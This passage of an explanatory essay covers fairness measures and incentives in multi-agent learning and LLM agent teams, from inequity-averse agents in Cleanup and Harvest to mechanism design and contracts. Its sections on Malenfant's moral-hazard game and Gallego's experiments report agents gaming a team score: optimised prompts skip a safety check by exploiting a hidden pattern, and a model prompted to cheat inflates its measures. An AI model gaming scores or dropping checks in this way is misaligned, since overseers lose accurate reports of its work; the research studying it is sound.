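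Most egalitarians value other things besides equality, so they can reply that throwing the points away is better in one respect but much worse overall. Some hold that equality matters only when it benefits someone, in which case Ann's loss doesn't count as an improvement at all. Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), rejected the objection's assumption that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He argued that if cruel people fare better than kind people, something is wrong with that outcome even if it is worse for nobody.

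Prioritarians, whose view Parfit set out in the same lecture, avoid the objection by giving equality no value of its own. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to add the square roots of the payoffs, so that an extra point counts for more if it goes to someone who has little. Mutual cooperation then scores 3.46, extortion 3.31 and mutual defection 2. Throwing away Ann's 1.82-point advantage lowers the score for extortion to 2.76, and no loss to anyone can raise it.

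A prioritarian still has to decide how much extra weight to give the worse-off. Using square roots ranks mutual defection below a defector paired with a cooperator, which scores 2.24, but ranking by the lowest payoff alone would reverse that order. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a deeper objection in 2009. Prioritarians give extra weight to a badly off person's gains even when nobody else is involved, such as when choosing between a safe and a risky treatment for one patient. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argued that trading off one person's own gains and losses is morally different from trading off the interests of different people, and that prioritarianism misses this difference.

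The difference matters in practice to a designer because agents can raise their equality index, but not a prioritarian score, by destroying payoffs.

### Agents that dislike unequal payoffs

Some researchers build a concern for fairness into the agents themselves. The usual model comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), who assumed that people dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more. In a group of N agents, agent i's utility is:

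Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × (sum of the others' leads over i) − β/(N − 1) × (sum of i's leads over the others)

Here rᵢ is the agent's payoff, α is its weight on being behind (often called envy), and β is its weight on being ahead (often called guilt). Fehr and Schmidt argued that envy is usually stronger than guilt, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. The table gives a player's utility in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

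| Player's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5α |
| Defect | 5 − 5β | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth more than defecting once the guilt parameter β is above 0.4. When β is above 0.4 for both players, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even in a single round.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, however large the weights are. Both players get 1 point, so there is no inequality for either to dislike. A player who switched to cooperation would drop to 0 points and fall 5 points behind the other.

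Guilt therefore turns the dilemma into something like the stag hunt, where the best choice depends on what you expect your partner to do. With β = 0.6 and no envy, cooperating is the better choice if your partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Adding envy at α = 0.6 raises that threshold to 80%, because envy makes being exploited worse and so makes cooperation riskier.

On the other hand, envy protects players against extortion. If Bob always cooperates with Ann, he averages 1.91 points and is 1.82 behind her, so his utility is 1.91 − 1.82α. If he always defects, they both get 1 point and his utility is 1. Once α is above 0.5, he prefers to defect. This could explain why some of the students who faced extortionate programs refused to cooperate, even though refusing lowered their own scores. It also means that an envious player will sometimes choose to make both players worse off in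 order to close the gap between them.

### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

In 2018 Hughes and colleagues gave these preferences to reinforcement learning agents in two simulated worlds that researchers still use. Groups of five agents ate apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when too much waste builds up in a river, and an agent that leaves the orchard to clean the river earns nothing for it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. Agents in both worlds could fine each other. Each fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that imposed it.

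Selfish learners did badly in both worlds. In Cleanup, guilt, meaning a dislike of being ahead, solved the problem. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total payoff was high. Envy did not help there, because fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could preserve the apples by fining agents that took too many. Each fine destroyed as many points as 51 apples provide. Hughes and colleagues found that groups lost a huge number of points to fines, so the number of apples eaten would have overstated how well these groups did.

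Guilt-averse agents were also easy to exploit. They sustained cooperation in Cleanup only when they made up a large part of the group, since a selfish agent could stay in the orchard and eat apples that grew because of the others' cleaning.

These preferences may have succeeded more because of timing than because of fairness. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so a learning program has trouble connecting the damage to its cause. The penalty for being ahead or behind comes immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefits disappeared.

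A strong penalty for being ahead can also stop agents from producing anything. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents with these preferences in newer versions of both worlds. When Cleanup agents could see each other's rewards and were strongly averse to being ahead, they stopped eating apples. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaning will soon produce apples for both. No agent gets ahead if none of them eat, so the agents had in effect learned to keep rewards equal by making everyone worse off.

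Mohamed and colleagues avoided this with agents that estimated each other's rewards from their own experience and predicted each agent's future rewards. The table compares five of these agents with five that added the others' rewards to their own.

| Result in Cleanup | Agents that valued the others' rewards | Agents that disliked inequality and looked ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 1,530 | About 12% less |
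| Division of apples | The poorest agent got nothing | About a fifth each |
| Division of cleaning | Two agents did 96% | About a fifth each |
| Nash welfare | 70 | 270 |

Nash welfare is based on the geometric mean of the agents' payoffs. It falls sharply if one agent gets almost nothing and, unlike the equality index, also falls if everyone gets less. A designer who looked only at total payoff would have chosen the group in which the poorest agent got nothing. The better result disappeared when agents could see only the part of the map around them. Looking ahead then gave misleading estimates, and the inequality-averse groups stopped cooperating.

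### Equal rewards from a shrinking resource

Agents can share a resource equally while they destroy it. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Harvest with four kinds of reward. The table shows each pair's earnings per step and how equally the two agents shared them.

| What the agents learned from | Combined payoff per step | Equality index |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.49 | 0.99 |
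| Average reward of the pair | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Own reward, with a penalty for inequality | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Both agents' future rewards, with a preference for equality | 0.72 | 0.96 |

In Harvest, the selfish pair of agents had the highest equality score, but it left hardly any apples by the end of the game, as did the agents with a penalty for inequality. The most productive pair earned almost 50% more than the selfish pair because it ate at a steady rate and let the apples grow back. Both agents in a pair can reach the apples, so they easily end up with similar amounts however badly they manage the supply. Wei and colleagues trained each method with only one random seed in Harvest, so the exact figures could change in a repeat. But the selfish pair's result still shows that agents can score high on equality while overharvesting.

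They also varied how strongly the agents preferred equality. In groups of five, a wide range of settings made no significant difference to the group's performance in Harvest. An extreme preference for equality helped somewhat but did not fully prevent the decline. In tests with pairs of agents, making them care more about each other's rewards was more effective.

In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues measured how equally the agents shared the cleaning as well as the rewards. Pairs with a penalty for inequality scored 0.60 for equality of rewards but only 0.22 for equality of cleaning. They reduced the gap in rewards mainly by leaving some apples for the agent that cleaned, and did not clean more often as a group. An index of rewards alone can't distinguish this arrangement from one in which both agents do their share of the cleaning.

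### Training agents on fairness itself

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) used the ultimatum game to study what happens as fairness gradually replaces payoff as the agents' goal. In their simulation, a proposer and a responder repeatedly divided 1 point. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chose one of the same amounts as the least it would accept. Each agent kept separate estimates of its own future payoff and of a fairness reward, which it received whenever both players earned the same amount. It chose its actions using a weighted average of the two estimates, with weight ω on fairness.

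With no weight on fairness, proposers offered half about 85% of the time, and this increased to almost every time as the weight, ω, rose. The responders' behaviour changed less steadily. With a fairness reward of 0.2, they mostly insisted on half at ω = 0.2, mostly accepted less at ω = 0.5, and mostly insisted on half again at ω = 0.8. Proposers almost always offered half at ω = 0.5 and ω = 0.8, so the two players' payoffs were equal at both settings. The difference between the responders would have shown only if a proposer had offered less than half.

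As ω approached 1, responders used all three minimums about equally often, including 0.8. A responder with a minimum of 0.8 rejects an offer of half, which leaves both players with nothing. Their payoffs are equal, so they still get the fairness reward. If this happens in a third of rounds, each player's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the two players' payoffs are equal in every round.

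Zhang and colleagues also tested proposers that cared only about their own payoff and saw only their own last offer. These proposers made low offers when responders gave little weight to fairness, but learned to offer half when that weight was large enough. An agent that can refuse a bad deal may therefore get fair treatment from a selfish partner, which a guilt-averse agent in Cleanup could not do.

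*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied populations of agents with different moral rewards. Sixteen agents repeatedly chose partners and played a prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 4, instead of the usual 5, for defecting on a cooperator. Some agents learned from their own payoffs, and others from rewards based on ideas in moral philosophy.

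An agent with the equality reward got 1 when both players earned the same amount and 0 when one exploited the other, so it did best by matching its partner's move. Mutual defection was as good for it as mutual cooperation. An agent with the kindness reward got a fixed amount each time it cooperated, whatever its partner did, so it had no reason to stop cooperating with a defector. These rewards turn the equality index and the cooperation rate into training goals, and they have the same weaknesses as those measures.

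Other agents were rewarded according to the pair's total payoff, or lost points for defecting against a partner whose last move was cooperative. Antisocial agents gained from harm or inequality. Agents could see everyone's last move before they chose a partner, which gave them a reason to appear cooperative but also helped selfish agents find cooperators to exploit. Tennant and colleagues found that some kinds of moral agent led selfish agents to cooperate more, so the effect of a moral reward depends on the whole population as well as on the agent that has it. They also cite a 2020 study by Kevin McKee and colleagues, in which groups of only altruistic agents earned more in total but shared it less equally.

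### What a fairness measure has to specify

A fairness score means little unless its author says what the agents are dividing. In one of Mohamed and colleagues' tests, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points and the others valued it at 1. All five ate about the same number of apples, so the first two earned about twice as much. If they had eaten exactly the same number, the equality index would be 1 for apples and 0.83 for payoffs. Both figures are correct, so a designer has to decide which one matters. The designer also has to decide whether to count work, which the usual index ignores unless it affects payoffs.

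Whom the measure compares can matter even more, as with the cartel's customers. If blue agents demand 70 of every 100 points from red agents, an index calculated separately for each colour could be 1 for both.

An unequal division can also become fair over time. In Escape Room, another of Mohamed and colleagues' games, at least three of five agents must each give up 1 point to pull a lever. The others can then leave through a door and earn 10 points each. The group does best when three agents get −1 and two get 10, for a total of 17 points and an equality index of 0.22. If the agents take turns, each averages 3.4 points over many games and the long-run index is 1. If the same three always pull the lever, the long-run index stays at 0.22. Calculating the index for each game and then averaging would give 0.22 in both cases.

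Every group that learned to open the door relied on the same agents to do the unrewarded work each time. Mohamed and colleagues then gave agents a running record of how much each had earned in earlier games. This spread the work more evenly, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was.

The score also depends on the baseline used for the payoffs. If Ann and Bob each received 10 extra points, the gap between them would stay the same, but their score would rise from 0.84 to 0.96. We could instead count only what each player gains over mutual defection, which is what they would get if they failed to cooperate. Ann's gain is then 2.73 and Bob's is 0.91, and the score falls to 0.75. Mutual defection, which gets a perfect score on the original payoffs, has no score on this baseline because neither player has gained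 anything to divide.

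## What happens when language model agents are optimised for a team score?

Developers who train a group of agents often give every agent the same reward for the group's result, which avoids the question of how to divide the gains. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) argues that this shared reward does not capture what each agent contributed. The team score can be high even if some agents do nothing useful, or if the whole team skips work that the designer wanted done.

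### Holmström's team problem

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed shared rewards in 1982. Suppose five people split a project's earnings equally. One of them could do an extra task that would cost them 3 points of effort and raise the earnings by 10. The group would gain 7 points overall, but the person doing the work would get only 2 of the 10 points and so lose 1. An agent with a share α of the result gains from making an effort only if:

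α × (gain to the team) > cost to the agent

Here each person would need a share of more than 30%, and five people cannot all have that much. Holmström showed that if nobody can observe individual effort and the team divides exactly what it earns, generally no way of dividing it leads everyone to make the best level of effort. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for this kind of problem, in which people bear the burden of actions that others cannot see.

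*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns the problem into a text game for two agents. Each agent has a case with several options and can see how valuable each option is, but not which one is unsafe. In the query stage, an agent can either give up 0.10 points to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe, or earn 0.35 by answering an easy question about visible information. In the warning stage, an agent that queried can post an anonymous note for its partner. In the decision stage, each agent chooses an option from its own case. It earns 0.15 points for choosing the most valuable safe option, and both agents earn another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

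For example, an agent's options might be worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, where the 13 option is unsafe. Without a warning, the agent would probably choose 13. If its partner queries and warns it, the agent can choose 8 instead. The table shows one agent's payoff, assuming that warnings are accurate and that agents choose correctly only when warned.

| Agent's move | Partner queries | Partner doesn't query |
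|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answer the easy question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is another stag hunt. Both agents querying is a Nash equilibrium, and so is neither querying. An agent should query only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will. In a team of ten, where all ten must choose correctly, it would need to be about 99% sure of each of the others. If each query deducts between 0.15 and 0.30 points, two agents who both query still earn more than two who don't, but either would earn more by stopping while the other continued.

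### Do models follow the incentive?

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always did its part. Team success was worth 1 point in total, and the agent received a share α of it. By querying, the agent gave up 0.35 points and paid the query cost k, so querying was better for the agent only if:

α > 0.35 + k

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needed a share of more than 45%. Malenfant tested 67 combinations of share and cost, and each model made 45 decisions per combination. The table shows how often each model queried when querying lowered its own payoff and when querying raised it. The last column shows the average difference between the share at which the model switched and the predicted share.

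| Model | Queries when querying lowered its payoff | Queries when querying raised its payoff | Average error of the predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.4% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 99.5% | No threshold |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% | No threshold |

All five models almost always identified the higher-scoring action when asked, so the differences do not come from poor arithmetic. Fable often acknowledged that querying would lower its score by 0.05 points, then queried anyway to protect its partner from an unsafe choice. Opus followed the incentive close to the threshold but often ignored it further below.

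Querying benefited the pair in every combination, because success added at least 1 point and the agent gave up at most 0.75. The models that followed the incentive most closely were therefore the least helpful when their share was small. The test displayed the payoffs of both actions, so it shows whether models act on a stated incentive, not whether they would work one out for themselves.

Behaviour in this test did not predict success in the full game. With real partners and a query cost of 0.10, Fable queried only 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded. Sol's teams always succeeded. At costs of 0.20 and 0.25, Sol still queried about 80% of the time, although an agent in a pair that always queried would have earned more by stopping.

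Sol and Opus both succeeded less often in larger teams, but for different reasons. In teams of ten, Sol still queried 96% of the time, but only 68.9% of its teams succeeded. That is close to the rate expected from independent mistakes. If each agent independently chooses correctly 96% of the time, all ten will do so in 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of games. Opus queried 90% of the time in pairs but only 14.7% of the time in teams of ten. Its success rate fell from 77.8% in pairs to 31.1% in teams of three, and none of its teams of six or more succeeded. A low team score can therefore come from a few mistakes in a large team or from agents that have mostly stopped helping.

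### Perfect scores without checking

Malenfant then optimised the models' instructions with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews records of its own games and their scores and proposes better prompts. The score was the game's average payoff per agent. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The agents no longer needed to query because Malenfant had deliberately designed the game so that the most valuable option was always the unsafe one, without telling them. In three separate optimisation runs, Muse learned to avoid that option and choose the next most valuable. Two agents that do this can also answer their easy questions, so each earns 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1 point, compared with only 0.55 if both query.

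Malenfant tested the finished prompts in two altered versions of the game. In one, an option's value was unrelated to its safety. In the other, the least valuable option was always unsafe. The table shows team success in each version.

| Prompts | Original game | No regularity | Reversed regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, before optimisation | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Muse, three optimised prompts | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
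| Opus, optimised prompt that always queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus, two optimised prompts that rarely query | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |

Team success in the original game gives no reason to prefer any one of the three Opus prompts. During optimisation, the prompt that always queried had an average payoff of 0.55, while the other two had 1. A designer who selected on average payoff would therefore have discarded the only prompt that survived both changes.

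Some of Muse's improvement may have come from better formatting. Before optimisation, its agents followed the required format at every stage less than half the time. The game replaced any unreadable final answer with the most valuable option, which was always wrong in the original game and always right in the reversed one. The first row of the table may therefore overstate how well unoptimised Muse coped with the changes.

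Team success is also a poor measure of safety here. When Malenfant programmed the same shortcut into a simple agent, the agent chose an unsafe option 26.7% of the time in the game with no regularity. In the reversed game, it never chose an unsafe option, because the second most valuable option was safe, but it still failed every time, only because a better safe option was available.

The shortcut is a failure if the designer wants agents to check for hidden dangers when the usual pattern may not hold. If the designer only wants correct choices in the original game, the shortcut is better than querying because it achieves the same result without the extra step. The experiment is strong evidence that prompt optimisation can remove a useful check without lowering the team score. But it used a deliberately perfect pattern, so it can't show how often this happens in real tasks. Optimisation also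 didn't always remove the check. OLMo3.1-32B reached 91.1% team success while querying 98.4% of the time, whereas Qwen3.6-27B reached 77.1% without querying at all.

### Rewarding checks that make a difference

A query helps only if the agent passes on the result and its partner uses it, so rewarding agents for every query would not solve the problem. Before optimisation, Gemma-2-2B queried 77.8% of the time, but its partner received a correct warning and acted on it only 9.2% of the time, and its teams never succeeded.

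Malenfant's proposed remedy, CREDIT, rewards queries for their effect on the outcome. It works in four steps:

1. It creates four versions of each training game that look identical to the agents but differ in which options are unsafe. No rule based only on visible information can give the right answer in all four.
2. It replays each game with and without an agent's query, and calculates how much the query raised the score after subtracting its cost and the 0.35 points the agent gave up.
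3. It gives an agent credit only if the agent queries in all four versions and each query raises the score. The credit equals the smallest of the four gains.
4. It improves the instructions for querying, warning and deciding separately, then tests them together. The final score includes both the credit and the team's worst result across the four versions.

With CREDIT, all of Muse's and Opus's prompts led to querying and team success in every test game, including both altered versions. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B reached 42.2% team success in the original game, compared with 2.9% under ordinary prompt optimisation. It queried 99% of the time, so most of its remaining failures came from poor warnings or from agents that did not use them correctly.

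CREDIT kept agents querying, but it also taught them to query when they had no need to. In the reversed game, the most valuable option is always safe, so an agent can choose it without querying. Muse and Opus still queried every time. None of Opus's queries improved the result, and with each one the agent lost 0.10 points and missed out on the 0.35 it could have earned.

The credit rule may explain little of the success with Opus. If both agents query and choose correctly, the average payoff is 0.55. If one skips its query and its partner guesses correctly anyway, the average is 0.775. Querying lowers the score by 0.225 in that version, so the agent gets no credit for querying in any version. For this reason, all three Opus prompts ended training with zero credit, although they made no mistakes. Opus already queried 90% of the time before optimisation, and the other parts of CREDIT may have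 been enough to keep it querying.

A designer can use CREDIT only if they know which check to protect, know the hidden facts during training, and can replay games with those facts changed. These conditions are easy to meet in a small text game but much harder when agents work with real customers or live computer systems.

### Agents that stop contributing

An agent can also become useless to its team without having any interests of its own. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that solves mathematics problems with two agents. One plans and checks the work, and the other carries out the steps. Both are the same model with different instructions, and reinforcement learning gives them a shared reward for a correct final answer.

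After training, the second agent often returned a blank response or copied the planner. Zhang and colleagues measured its influence by hiding each of its responses from the model and recording how much the next response changed. Its influence had fallen well below the planner's. The system scored 75.0% on a set of 500 problems before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems.

Part of the cause was that the training method divided each conversation's effect on the model by its number of turns, to avoid favouring long conversations. If two conversations reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Conversations in which one agent did little were shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the division helped but did not fully solve the problem, so Zhang and colleagues also rewarded steps that influenced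 what came next. However, an agent can influence its partner without helping it.

Another option is to estimate an agent's Shapley value, which is its average contribution across all the teams it could join. This takes many comparisons, since ten agents can form 1,024 teams (counting the empty one) and twenty can form over a million. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), even estimates based on samples of teams require too much computation for large industrial systems.

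### Social measures as feedback

Gallego found a case in which extra measures improved the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to control ten agents in Cleanup, where apples stop growing if the river becomes too dirty. In this version, an agent lost 1 point each time it cleaned the river. The models revised their programs three times. In one condition, their feedback contained only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also contained scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The instruction in both conditions was to maximise reward.

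In the table, efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Sustainability is the average step, out of 1,000, at which agents collected rewards, so a higher number means apples lasted longer. Equality can be negative because agents can lose points.

| Model and feedback | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 | 386 |
| Gemini, reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 | 433 |
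| Claude, reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 | 233 |
| Claude, reward and social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 | 295 |

All three measures improved together for both models. Each condition had only three runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the efficiency results for the two Gemini conditions overlapped. In Gathering, a simpler world without cleaning, the extra feedback barely changed efficiency.

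Gallego attributes the difference to "feedback aliasing", which occurs when two opposite mistakes produce the same score. Suppose a group does best with four cleaners and earns equally little with two or seven. A low reward alone is then not enough to determine whether to add cleaners or remove them. Having too few lowers sustainability because apples run out early, whereas having too many lowers equality because the cleaners lose points while others eat. Efficiency is just the average reward in different units, so any useful new information must have come from the other measures.

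The programs are consistent with this explanation. With social measures, Gemini and Claude wrote programs that assigned more cleaners as the river became dirtier. With reward alone, they used fixed roles, and in one program only four of the ten agents could ever clean. Gallego did not test the measures one at a time, so it is unclear which helped.

Even with these improvements, a model can manipulate the measures. When Gallego separately prompted a model to cheat, it found ways to raise both the reward and the social measures.

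### Choosing a different target

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) made a social measure the target, either efficiency or the payoff of the worst-off agent, and applied more search. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly changed the prompts, feedback and tools that another model used to write programs for Cleanup, and kept each change that raised the target score. Each optimised result in the table is an average over two runs.

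| Model and target | Efficiency | Equality | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, before the search | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini, efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini, lowest payoff | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet, before the search | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet, efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet, lowest payoff | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the target was efficiency, the equality index rose even though the worst-off agent lost more points than before. The most efficient programs made the same agents clean every time. When the target was the worst-off agent's payoff, the coding agent added a way to share the cleaning in all four runs. In three, agents took turns, and in the fourth, they all switched between cleaning and eating at the same time. Sharing the cleaning reduced efficiency by 1% for Gemini and 18% for Claude Sonnet.

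Luck probably explains only a small part of the gain. The coding agent kept any change that raised the score, so some changes may have been kept because of lucky results, but the average over all the programs written at each step also improved. Gallego inspected the final code from all 12 runs, including four in Gathering, and found no attempts to game the evaluation. The coding agent could not edit the simulator or the code that checked the programs, which removed some of the easiest ways to cheat.

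Gallego also tried GEPA, which could change only the prompt. One run used Claude Sonnet and aimed to raise the lowest payoff of any agent. It produced a program in which every agent cleaned and none ate. The equality index was 1, but each agent lost almost 300 points, so the failure was visible in the lowest payoff, the measure being optimised.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that measures work better as diagnostics than as targets. Gallego's earlier experiment supports this, because the models used equality and sustainability to find mistakes but were not told to raise those measures. However, the lowest payoff also worked well as a target. It tracked something Gallego wanted for its own sake, and a program could raise it only by making the worst-off agent better off.

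Whether agents can score well without doing the burdensome work seems at least as important. In Malenfant's original game, agents could choose correctly without querying, and the score rewarded them for not querying. In Cleanup, no apples grow if nobody cleans, so a program cannot get a high reward by skipping the work. It can only change who does it, which is why efficiency still led to an unfair division.

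The amount of search does not explain the difference by itself. Muse found its shortcut after 263 to 485 of a possible 6,000 evaluations. Gallego's coding agent tested about 90 changes across 12 runs without any apparent gaming, and many of those changes required several new programs and repeated games. More search makes a shortcut easier to find, but a few hundred attempts can be enough if the shortcut is simple.

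The form of optimisation affects how easily a designer can notice what went wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that people can read an optimised prompt, unlike changes to a model's weights, but may still struggle to predict how a small change in wording will affect behaviour. Malenfant could read the shortcut in Muse's prompts, but needed the altered games to measure its effects.

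Making an agent's partners copies of itself removes some conflicts but doesn't prevent shortcuts. In both of Gallego's experiments, one program controlled every agent, so no agent could gain by refusing to follow the shared plan. Gallego acknowledges that this turns the social dilemma into a scheduling problem. Malenfant's optimiser also improved a shared set of instructions for the whole team, yet the team learned to skip the check. Neither researcher tested teams in which different owners had each optimised their own agent, which is where Holmström's problem would matter most.

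## Can mechanism design remove the incentive to game a measure?

A designer who controls a whole team can give it one plan, but agents with different owners need a reason to follow one. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, deals with this problem. The designer chooses a mechanism, the rules that turn agents' actions or reports into outcomes and payments, so that agents who pursue only their own interests produce the result the designer wants. For example, eBay changed its rules to stop sellers from punishing buyers for honest ratings. An agent gains nothing by gaming the measure if honest behaviour already earns it the most.

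### Paying for the harm to others

A mechanism is incentive compatible if every agent does best by reporting truthfully what it wants. In the strongest version, this holds whatever the other agents report. The best-known example is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. It has three steps:

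1. Each agent reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it.
2. The mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total reported value.
3. Each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = (others' best total without the agent) − (others' total in the selected outcome)

Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 8 and 5. The first bidder wins. Without that bidder, the second would have received the painting, which they value at 8, so the winner pays 8 and gains 2. Bidding 9 would not lower the price, and bidding 7 would lose the painting. The second bidder could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8.

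The same reasoning works for any set of outcomes. An agent's gain is its own value for the selected outcome minus its payment, which equals:

(own value + others' total in the selected outcome) − (others' best total without the agent)

The agent can't change the last term, so it wants the highest possible total, and an honest report leads the mechanism to select the outcome with that total. The payment compares the outcome with and without the agent, much as CREDIT compares a team's score with and without a query.

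### One bidder with two names

This argument assumes that each bidder makes one report. Suppose a seller offers two goods, and two bidders value them only as a pair. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 8. If both are honest, bidder 1 wins and pays 8.

Bidder 2 could instead pose as two people who each bid 9 for a different one of the goods. Their bids total 18, so they beat bidder 1. If either false bidder were absent, the best total for everyone else would be bidder 1's 10. With both present, the total for everyone else is the other false bidder's 9. Each false bidder therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1.

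| | Honest bids | Bidder 2 uses two names |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of both goods | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
| Total payment | 8 | 2 |
| Winner's gain | 2 | 6 |
| True value of the result | 10 | 8 |

The mechanism still selects the highest reported total, but the reports no longer reflect what the goods are worth to anyone. The trick is risky if bidder 2 doesn't know the competing bid. If bidder 1 had bid 15, each false bidder would have paid 6, and bidder 2 would have spent 12 on goods worth 8.

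Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2004) that when bidders can use false names, no auction can do all three of the following: always give the goods to those who value them most, make honest bidding under one name the best choice, and ensure that nobody loses by taking part. As with whitewashing, the problem arises because identities are easy to create, so a designer may have to verify who is bidding.

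Checking identities does not prevent collusion. Suppose two real people each want one of the goods and value it at 4. If both bid honestly, they lose to bidder 1. If they agree to bid 9 each, they each pay 1 and gain 3, and the total value again falls from 10 to 8. Neither could gain by lying alone, because if only one bid 9, that person would win but pay 10 − 4 = 6 for a good worth 4.

VCG payments may also fail to cover costs. Suppose a shared project costs 10 and is worth 8 to one person and 7 to another. It is worth building, but the first person pays only 10 − 7 = 3 and the second 10 − 8 = 2, so someone else must supply the other 5. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result for trade in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and either might value the good more, no voluntary mechanism can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens without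 an outside subsidy.

Agents also have to know how much each outcome is worth to them. In an auction of 20 goods, a bidder may have to value more than a million combinations. An agent that bids for someone else can honestly report its best estimate and still be wrong about what that person wants.

### A tax policy that learns

If nobody can derive good rules from theory, a designer can try to learn them from simulations. Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at Salesforce did this in *The AI Economist* (2020). Agents with different skills gathered materials, traded them and built houses to earn coins. A planner set income tax rates and divided the revenue equally among the agents. Both the agents and the planner used reinforcement learning, so the planner had to find taxes that still worked after the agents had adapted to them.

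The planner's target was total income multiplied by an equality index. The learned taxes scored 16% higher on this target than the best standard policy tested. The standard policies included one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

Some agents learned to reduce their taxes by shifting income between tax periods. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 50 coins in each period and 10% on any further coins. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 40 in total, but if it earns nothing in the first period and 100 in the second, it pays only 25. The tax depends on income per period, which the agent can change without changing its total income. The planner still did better than the standard policies because it learned while agents were using such tactics.

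The agents' adaptation could not correct the target itself. With the version of the equality index that runs from 0 to 1, the planner's score for N agents is:

total income − (sum of the income gaps between all pairs)/(N − 1)

If the richest agent earns and keeps one more coin, total income rises by 1. The agent's lead over each of the other N − 1 agents also rises by 1, which raises the subtracted term by 1 and cancels the gain. The richest agent's extra income therefore doesn't change the planner's score unless taxes redistribute some of it. Some people would accept that judgement, but it comes from the formula the researchers chose, not from anything the planner learned.

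### Binding contracts

Agents can also change their own incentives by agreeing to transfer points. Suppose Ann and Bob sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator must give the cooperator 2.5 of the 5 points. If Bob cooperates, Ann now gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She does better by cooperating in both cases, and so does Bob. The contract creates no new points, and if both cooperate, neither has to transfer any.

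In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let one learning agent propose a contract that moved rewards between agents depending on what they did, and the others could accept or refuse it. They proved that with a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group its highest possible total reward. Contracts also raised the total reward in their experiments, which included versions of Harvest and Cleanup.

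The guarantee does not cover how agents divide the total. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that contracts of this kind can lead to very unequal payoffs. For example, Ann could offer a contract that makes both players cooperate but requires Bob to give her 1.9 points each time. Bob would get 1.1 points and Ann 4.9. If he can only accept or refuse, he should accept, because refusing would lead to mutual defection, which would give him only 1. The cooperation rate would be 100% and the total payoff 6, the highest possible.

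Both players also have to agree to the payments. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fails if each player can commit to payments without the other's consent.

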